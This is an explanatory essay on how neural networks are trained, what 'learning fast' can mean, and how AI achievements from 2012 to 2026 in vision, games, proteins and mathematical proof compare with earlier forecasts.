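# How fast deep learning has advanced, and what its systems learn

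## How a neural network learns, and four meanings of learning fast

Deep learning is a way to make computer programs without writing out the rules they follow. Programmers set up a neural network, which is a general-purpose formula with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. They then run a procedure that changes the parameters little by little until the formula's outputs fit a collection of examples. Early versions date from the 1950s, but the method took over computer vision only after 2012, when a network almost halved the error rate in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand classes (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, *Deep Learning for AI*, 2021). Fourteen years later, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described language models that operate computers and carry out research projects.

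"Fast" has at least four meanings when people conclude from this record, as many do, that the systems learn very fast. The conclusion may be true, but the record bears directly on only one of those meanings. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the learning works.

### Layers, parameters and one step of training

A network processes its input in layers. A picture or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies those numbers by its parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear operation. A common one replaces every negative number with zero. The layer then passes the new list to the next layer, which does the same with its own parameters. Bengio and his co-authors believe that depth helps because each layer can combine the previous layer's features into more abstract ones. They point out that deep networks often do better on new cases than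 shallow networks with the same number of parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last layer outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Before training, the parameters are random, so the probabilities are useless. Training repeats a short cycle that starts with the network predicting the next token. A program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and computes the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction was. It then works backwards through the layers to find, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Together, these values are called the gradient. Finally, the program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

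This is gradient descent. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the update as a single line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is all the parameters together, t counts the steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η (eta) sets the step size. In practice the program usually averages the gradient over a small batch of examples before each update, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

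A network with one parameter can show how gradient descent works. Suppose the formula is "output = θ × input", θ starts at 1, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the squared error, it equals 16 and its gradient is −16, so raising θ slightly will reduce the loss. With a learning rate η of 0.01, θ moves from 1 to 1.16, the output becomes 2.32 and the loss drops to about 13.5. More steps bring θ close to 3, the correct value. With η at 0.3, the first step moves θ to 5.8, which raises the output to 11.6 and nearly doubles the loss to about 31.

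Machine-learning researchers call η, the size of a training step, the "learning rate". The name can mislead, because doubling η may either shorten training or cause it to fail, and η is none of the four speeds that people have in mind when they say that AI learns fast.

### Loss and perplexity

The standard loss for text is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, minus the logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, about 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, since a token that was given a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9 to the sum before averaging.

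Researchers also report the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Here the perplexity is about 2.15, so on these three tokens the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely options.

With logarithms to base 2, the same sum is measured in bits, and for the three tokens it is about 3.3 bits. Greene (2026) shows in *Compression and Intelligence* that anyone who has the model can store the text in very nearly that many bits and recover it exactly. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits are needed to store it.

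Comparing losses between models can mislead, because the loss is an average per token and developers cut text into tokens in different ways. If another model had divided the same words into two longer tokens and given the whole stretch the same overall probability (one in ten), its loss would be 1.15 instead of 0.77, although it had predicted the text equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives this as one of two obvious problems with comparing companies by perplexity. The other is that perplexity covers only the first stage of a model's training.

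### Three places where learning happens

That first stage is pretraining. The model learns by predicting each next token in a very large body of text. The text itself contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or work through problems.

Developers then train the model further. Some of this training uses the same method on selected worked examples, but the larger change since 2023 has come from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. On a mathematics problem, the score may be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton observe that a label for one of N categories carries at most log₂ N bits, or about ten bits for a thousand categories,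 and that a reward also carries only a few bits. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, even if the attempt ran to thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning from a random start is therefore slow, and it works far better on a model that has already learned useful patterns in pretraining. Pachocki says that results in mid-2023 convinced OpenAI it could scale up this kind of training for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

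Raschka's rule of thumb is that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. The division is probably less clear-cut, but the two stages can certainly advance separately. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's base models differed little in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits nearly all of the company's progress in that time to work done after pretraining.

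Unlike pretraining and reinforcement learning, in-context learning does not change the model's parameters. It happens while someone is using a finished model. The prompt contains a few examples of a task, and the model picks up the pattern and applies it to a new case. Researchers have ways to rule out the possibility that the model has merely recognised something from its training data. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses prompts in an invented language. Each prompt has new word stems and new endings, which mark features such as small or big and one or many. The model must then produce a combination of features that the examples left out, on a stem they never used. Because the endings change their meaning from prompt to prompt, the model cannot rely on stored vocabulary and has to work out the answer from the examples.

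Dherin, Munn and colleagues write in *Learning without training* (2025) that how models learn from examples in a prompt is still largely unknown, but they found a suggestive equivalence. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, gives mathematically the same result when it processes a question preceded by examples as when it processes the question alone with slightly different parameters in one layer. The examples act like a temporary edit to those parameters. The stored parameters don't change, and the effect is gone in the next conversation.

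Researchers can also make such an edit permanent. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with directly edited parameters did as well with no examples in the prompt as the unedited model did with about eight. The benefits of editing and of examples do not simply add up, though. Adding one example to the prompt lowered the edited models' scores by 5 to 18 points, because the edit had been fitted to prompts without examples, and the scores recovered only when more examples were added.

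### Four speeds

Headlines describe the field's progress per calendar year, meaning how much better the best systems are now than the best systems of a year ago. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, give a clear example in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted a trend to the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The trend compares different models, so more chips, better data or better methods could each have produced the acceleration without any model learning faster in any other sense.

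The number of hours it takes to train one system is a separate matter and depends heavily on hardware, because developers can divide the arithmetic of each step among thousands of chips working at once.

Another meaning of learning fast is needing few examples to acquire a skill, which researchers call sample efficiency. This comes closest to what people mean when they call a child a fast learner. In 2021 Bengio, LeCun and Hinton judged that networks needed many more examples than people do. They noted that a person can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, and attributed this to background knowledge gathered over years of watching the world. It is debatable whether to count those years, and whether to count a language model's pretraining when it picks up a task from three examples.

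The last meaning of learning fast is adaptation during use, or how much a trained model improves from what is in its prompt. This can take seconds, and a model can be very good at it even if its training was slow and wasteful by every other measure.

Faster hardware can shorten training without improving the other three kinds of learning speed. *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* (Sejnowski, 2020) gives the speed of the IBM 704, a two-million-dollar computer of 1958, as 12,000 multiplications a second, and that of a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone as 34 billion operations a second. Imagine a small network whose training takes 34 billion multiplications. The IBM machine would need about 33 days and the phone about one second. Training is nearly three million times faster on the phone, but sample efficiency is the same, because both machines go through the same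 examples in the same order and arrive at the same parameters. If the network is a simple one that sorts pictures and cannot use examples in a prompt, it does not adapt during use on either machine. The field has advanced only if somebody uses the 33 days saved for something better.

### Nobody writes the resulting program

People write the whole training procedure. Simon and colleagues list its ingredients as the network's architecture, the data, the loss to minimise and the update rule, and write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". Yet the training code for a language model contains no line about French grammar, long division or how to find a bug. If the model can do these things, it does them through an arrangement of its parameters that no person chose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki says that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness what comes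 out of a "much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a predictor on a very large body of data. He describes the result as "grown more than designed", as quoted by The AI Downside in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026).

A low loss does not show what a network has learned. A great many parameter settings can fit the same examples, and some amount to little more than a lookup table. Researchers have shown this by giving photographs random labels, so that there is no rule to find. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes how ordinary networks learn the random labels perfectly, while networks of the same kind still do well on real data. A network can therefore score perfectly on its training examples through memorisation alone. This is why developers test models on held-out data, which they have kept out of training, though even a good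 score there does not show which method the network uses.

Older theory gave little reason to expect neural networks to work. Sejnowski, who helped revive them in the 1980s, recalls two results that should have been impossible. First, the networks generalised from the small training sets that existed, although the theorems then available implied that they could not. The networks were tiny, usually with a single layer between input and output, but they already had orders of magnitude more parameters than ordinary statistical models. Second, gradient descent rarely got stuck, although it only takes steps that reduce the error and so should have stopped at the first local minimum it reached. Instead, the error would stay on a long plateau and then drop sharply.

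Part of the explanation for the second surprise is now fairly well understood. A network gets trapped only at a point where the loss rises in every direction, and with thousands or billions of parameters there is nearly always some direction that lowers it. There are also many good solutions, so networks that start from different random parameters end up in different places and perform about equally well. Sejnowski calls this "a haystack of needles". It makes training more likely to succeed, but it also makes it harder to predict which solution a network will reach.

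Generalisation has proved harder to explain. The classical theorems are true, but they give worst-case guarantees, which must hold for any data, including randomly labelled photographs. If a network can fit every possible labelling of its training set, the theorems cannot guarantee that fitting the actual labels will make it accurate on new data. Real photographs and sentences are very far from the worst case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls such guarantees too coarse for deep learning, and adds that they cannot explain why training settles on some of the solutions that fit the data and not others.

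In the 1980s, no one knew how well the method would work in larger networks. Many AI techniques of the period became impractical as problems grew, because the number of combinations to search exploded. By building bigger neural networks, Sejnowski writes, researchers found that the computation needed for training rose only in proportion to the number of parameters, and that performance kept improving as they added layers.

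Simon and colleagues think a proper theory is on its way. They can already point to simplified networks that mathematicians solve exactly, and to scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power. But these results mostly describe averages over a whole network, and the researchers concede that developers still find their methods largely by trial and error. They are optimistic in good part because networks are easy to measure. An experimenter can record every parameter, gradient and internal signal at any moment of training, then repeat the training with one thing changed.

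## The record of achievements from 2012 to 2026

People who say AI is advancing quickly usually have a list of firsts in mind. Such a list is good evidence of how much the field progresses each calendar year if experts had reason to think each task was hard and someone other than the developer could check the result. The checks have changed a great deal since 2012, from scoring against a contest's secret answer key to computer verification of proofs that no person has yet read in full.

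### From photographs to Olympiad problems

Before 2012, engineers usually designed the visual features that computers used to recognise objects. AlexNet, the network that won that year's ImageNet contest, learned its features from about 1.2 million labelled pictures. Its five best guesses included the right label for about 85% of the test photographs, against 74% for the runner-up. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so AlexNet could not have memorised them.

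The board game Go has too many positions for a program to search the way chess programs do. In 2015 the best Go programs still played like strong amateurs, and many researchers thought a win over a top professional was about a decade away. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in a public match. It combined search with networks that had learned from records of human games and then from games against itself. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, in which it played a series of poor moves after an unexpected move by Lee.

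Until 2020, developers normally trained a separate system for each language task, on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 could do many such tasks, though often only passably, after seeing a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI's researchers found that it answered all two-digit additions correctly, about 80% of three-digit additions and less than 10% of five-digit additions. They searched the training text for the three-digit sums in their test and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 was not simply repeating memorized answers.

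AlphaFold 2, also from Google DeepMind, followed later in 2020. It predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, a contest called CASP gives competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Competitors can't have trained on the answers, so this is one of the most reliable tests on the list. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is considered comparable with experiment.

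In mathematics, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the tipping point in the summer of 2025. That July, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for some of the world's best high-school students, enough for a gold-medal score. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. The mathematician Daniel Litt remarks in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every leading model has reached gold.

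### Open problems and computer-checked proofs

Unlike research questions, Olympiad problems have answers that their setters already know. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) recall that in April 2025 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel still knew of no new discovery by a language model, despite how much the models had memorised.

New proofs are also hard to check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who in 2013 announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and his repaired argument filled more than 500 pages. Mathematicians can avoid this uncertainty with a formal proof, which breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Helfgott's theorem got a formal proof in November 2026.

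Most of the formal proofs described here are written in Lean, a programming language made for writing such proofs. Its users share a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. Lean's kernel, the program that checks the steps of a proof, applies fixed rules and involves no language model. It cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about, so people still have to compare the two.

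Writing formal proofs used to be slow expert work. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used many AI agents to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into the formal proof language Lean. The work took 11 days and produced about 13 million lines of code. By 9 November, according to Quanta Magazine, the company could do the same job in 30 hours. This is one of very few entries in the record that compare the same task at two dates, and the time fell by a factor of nearly nine in about two months.

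### From single problems to 372 at once

To judge 2026, it helps to know how quickly people solved open mathematics problems before then. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and people solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. Thomas Bloom keeps a much longer list of Paul Erdős's problems, many of them obscure. Between January 2024 and August 2025 he moved 111 of them from "open" to "solved", though Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

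By mid-August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be run backwards, and it was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. OpenAI had also published its model Astra's solutions to ten open problems. Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help.

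On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, comparing the moment to Deep Blue's match with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the accompanying Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A valid formal proof still establishes the theorem it contains, but if it doesn't match the written proof, it is little evidence that the written argument is correct. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge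 and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November.

Then, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems from most areas of mathematics. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They estimate, very roughly, that a result cost between $100 and $1,000 on average.

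Xiaolei Wu, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), went through the group theory section and found almost all the field's major open problems in it. Wu had expected this to happen, but perhaps a year later.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level. They found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, later put the share of papers with proof code at about 45%, while Quanta Magazine put it at about a third. The three sources probably counted different things. More important, when Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had yet run the full set of checks on many of these proofs. The release as a whole therefore deserves less confidence than its best-examined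 results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results was a large step towards solving the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the full solution came six weeks later. Both results are about counting primes, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves.

Primes thin out in a regular way. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these shares for all the numbers up to a million predicts about 78,630 primes, roughly 130 more than the actual count of 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about how large this error can get as the numbers grow.

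In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the miss to a formula called the zeta function. Its input is a complex number, which one can picture as a point on a plane. The points where the function equals 0 are called zeros. Each relevant zero adds a wave to the miss. If the zero's horizontal position is β, the wave grows roughly like x^β as one counts primes up to x.

All the relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. They are symmetric about the centre line, so a zero at β has a partner at 1 − β. The error is therefore smallest if every zero lies on the line at 1/2, as Riemann's hypothesis states. The hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than the square root of x, which is also about how far the number of heads in x coin tosses tends to stray from its average.

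Until October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the edges of the strip that narrow towards nothing. OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that there are no zeros to the right of 7/8. By symmetry there are none to the left of 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

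There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below x = 10^24. Leaving aside smaller factors, the October theorem limits the error in the estimated count to about 10^21, or one part in 18. The full hypothesis limits it to about 10^12, or one part in 18 billion. The actual error at this x is known to be only about 1.7 × 10^10. Calculations like this had long agreed with the hypothesis, but no number of them could prove it for every x.

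On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had made with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas of the argument, divides it into three parts. The hardest part shows that certain sums over primes stay below a bound only slightly larger than √x throughout long stretches that occur arbitrarily far along the number line. A zero to the right of the centre line would make those sums exceed the bound, so no such zero exists. Symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

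There was no paper to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he released 17 million lines of Lean instead. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
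- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the checkers themselves are ordinary programs, and other people ran them too.

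Verification settled whether the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true but explained almost nothing about why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last.

It is also hard to say whose achievement it was. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account. By this account, Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler "toy" setting and steered the work to the right counterpart in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He singles out Claude's suggestion for how long a chain of constructions should be, a suggestion he expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline begins with an OpenAI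 announcement on 6 October, so some of the credit may belong to a competitor's model.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses the months of expert guidance and concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. He is right that the proof took more than a single prompt, but one collaboration can't establish his conclusion. Alpöge and Claude together were enough, but nobody ran the same search without Alpöge or with a less gifted mathematician. METR quotes a case from before August that points the other way. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician obtained an earlier Riemann-related result after telling Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and leaving the mathematical choices to the model.

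### Counting discoveries

Individual results do not show whether discoveries overall are arriving faster. In an August 2026 study, Cunningham and Rush had AI agents collect public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. They audited the data but warn that mistakes probably remain.

The change was sharpest in cyber security. These are their counts of reported vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use:

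| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown | Marked as found with AI or by an AI security group |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | at least 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

For cURL and OpenSSL, AI accounts for most of the increase in reported flaws. For Firefox and Microsoft, flaws credited to AI account for only a small part of it, and the rest could come from unrecorded AI use or from people looking harder. Many of the new finds are minor. In cURL, 22 of the 36 had the lowest severity rating. The number of flaws that attackers have exploited rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all reported flaws, although exploitation can lag behind discovery by months or years.

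METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but not every submission contains a discovery. Three problems from well-known lists had been solved with AI's help, which METR calls weak evidence.

None of its seven series on algorithms showed a clear change. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, kept improving at about its usual rate, and no gain in its playing strength was credited to AI. This puzzled Cunningham and Rush, since language models had set individual records in such areas. They suggest that people may have spent less on these problems, that the models may be less suited to them, or that companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

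The study was soon out of date on mathematics. Less than two months later came OpenAI's October release, which Leech and colleagues report includes apparent proofs for 90 problems on a list of the "top 500" in all of mathematics, or 18% of the list in one day. People had been solving the problems on Green's list at just under 2% a year, and at that rate 18% would take about ten years.

The comparison is rough, because the two lists contain different problems and AI systems, not mathematicians, rated the importance of those in the top 500. But the choice of list is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

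Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results of the October release, or 21%, which suggests that AI is not mainly good at counterexamples. A computer can sometimes refute a general claim by brute search, since a single case in which the claim fails is enough, whereas a proof has to cover every case. The zero-free strip result needed a proof, because the theorem covers infinitely many points and no search could have established it.

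### What a solved problem is evidence of

A model cannot have copied the proof of an open problem from its training data unless someone had already solved the problem and the people who listed it as open had missed the solution. That happened with some of the Erdős problems, but it is not a serious possibility for the Riemann hypothesis. Research mathematics is therefore better than any examination for ruling out the simplest form of memorisation.

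New results can still use old ideas, and mathematicians also combine known ideas in their work. The paper on the zero-free strip describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that build on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and he was stunned rather than dismissive.

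The ability exists, but that doesn't tell us how often it succeeds. The October release is unusual in giving the total number of problems, so a success rate can be calculated. OpenAI's model solved or advanced 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and fully solved about 6%. According to Leech and colleagues, the rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%, which suggests how much the rate depends on the choice of problems and the computing power used. Even 6% is remarkable for problems that specialists had failed to solve. But Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems, and without that explanation nobody can say what the rate would be on a different list. The rate is an even weaker guide to how the model would do on everyday questions or paid work.

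A finished proof also shows little about how the model learned to produce it. The 17 million lines of Lean would be equally valid whether Claude had practised on a thousand proofs or a billion. The field advanced from GPT-3, which failed at most five-digit sums in 2020, to other models that were settling century-old conjectures six years later, but this progress doesn't show how fast any one model learned. Outsiders have little evidence beyond the proofs themselves, since OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs.

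The record is also weighted towards subjects in which results are easy to check. METR points out that most science has no single number to track, and that physicists, chemists and biologists usually rely on the judgement of their peers. Easy checking lets outsiders confirm a success and gives reinforcement learning a score to train on, so models may be strongest where their achievements are easiest to document. But it evidently does not guarantee faster progress, because results in the algorithm contests in METR's study were easy to check and showed no clear acceleration.

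Even in mathematics, Lean cannot check all of the work. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, notes that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. A count of solved problems doesn't measure that work, because somebody had already thought each problem worth asking.

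## Forecasts compared with what happened

Before the AI results of 2026 came in, many researchers and professional forecasters wrote down what they expected, with dates and sometimes probabilities. Comparing those forecasts with the results can show how far the field's yearly progress exceeded expectations. It can't show whether the results were unimaginable, as people often call them, because nobody can check what everyone imagined.

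### Predictions that came too early

In 1958 the economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, and that one would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. The theorem prediction took 38 years if the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra that a program settled in 1996, counts as important, and as many as 68 if it doesn't. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Five years later *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky disputed the quotation.

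In 2016 Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists, because networks would outperform them within five years. Networks did get good at reading scans, but radiologists do other work too, and hospitals still employ them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's prediction as missed. By September 2026 the site had settled five predictions and counted one as correct, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. More careful forecasters had thought this very unlikely. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its hit rate is a poor guide to forecasters in general.

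### Contests for forecasters

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four standard tests. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. The record at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57% and the best model got 68%. Progress was slower than they expected on only one of the four tests, which measures whether a network still recognises pictures altered to fool it.

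The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the record on the due date would have been about 7%, and the MATH forecast would have been too high.

Steinhardt asked whether the forecasters had done a bad job. The prize pool was only $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years, and the contest's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which worked without that limit. The 50.3% that AI scored on MATH in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

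Forecasts improved with practice. Steinhardt entered his own forecast for the following year, and the result, 69.6%, was close to the middle of his range. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he ranked himself about equal with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, followed by AI experts in a separate tournament and then superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other subjects.

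That tournament, held in 2022, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

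### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, have surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The first survey had 352 respondents, and the second, in 2022, had about 700. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey and 1,580 for the 2024 survey.

In one question, respondents estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance barely moved between the first two surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but a year later, in the 2023 survey, it was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents this 13-year shift alongside the surveys' weaknesses. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which may explain much of the change, although the 2023 survey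 also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two.

The answers depend heavily on wording. Grace's team also asked in 2023 when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, and the median date was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Only about 15% of those invited took part. A commenter on AI Impacts' post about the survey worried that researchers who don't care about AI risk had ignored the invitation, but acknowledged that Grace's team had looked for such a bias in the answers to individual questions and found no evidence of it.

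Expert opinion has not moved steadily in one direction, either. Müller and Bostrom put a similar question to several groups in 2012 and 2013. Their *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports a pooled median of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. That is twenty years earlier than Grace's respondents gave in 2022. Part of the gap comes from who answered. Müller and Bostrom's sample included people at a conference on general AI, whose median was 2040, while the median among highly cited AI researchers was 2050. Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. The standard deviation of the pooled answers was 153 years.

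Mathematics offers a clearer test because the result is already known. In December 2024, the median respondent to Grace's survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium problems, in about 2054. AI has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, so the median was almost certainly decades too late. This holds even if we discount that proof because Alpöge steered it and count only OpenAI's October results.

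A panel of experts answered an easier version of this question in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) reports a median probability of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The event happened before the deadline, so that forecast was not wrong. The spread of the forecasts is more informative, since a quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

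### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

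Todd, a member of the same expert panel, also made forecasts. He was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, but his forecast was still far too low.

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
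| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third row is a time horizon, which measures a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. Todd did better there, and his forecast of six hours still looked about right in October. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The underestimates were mostly about what AI can do and how well it sells.

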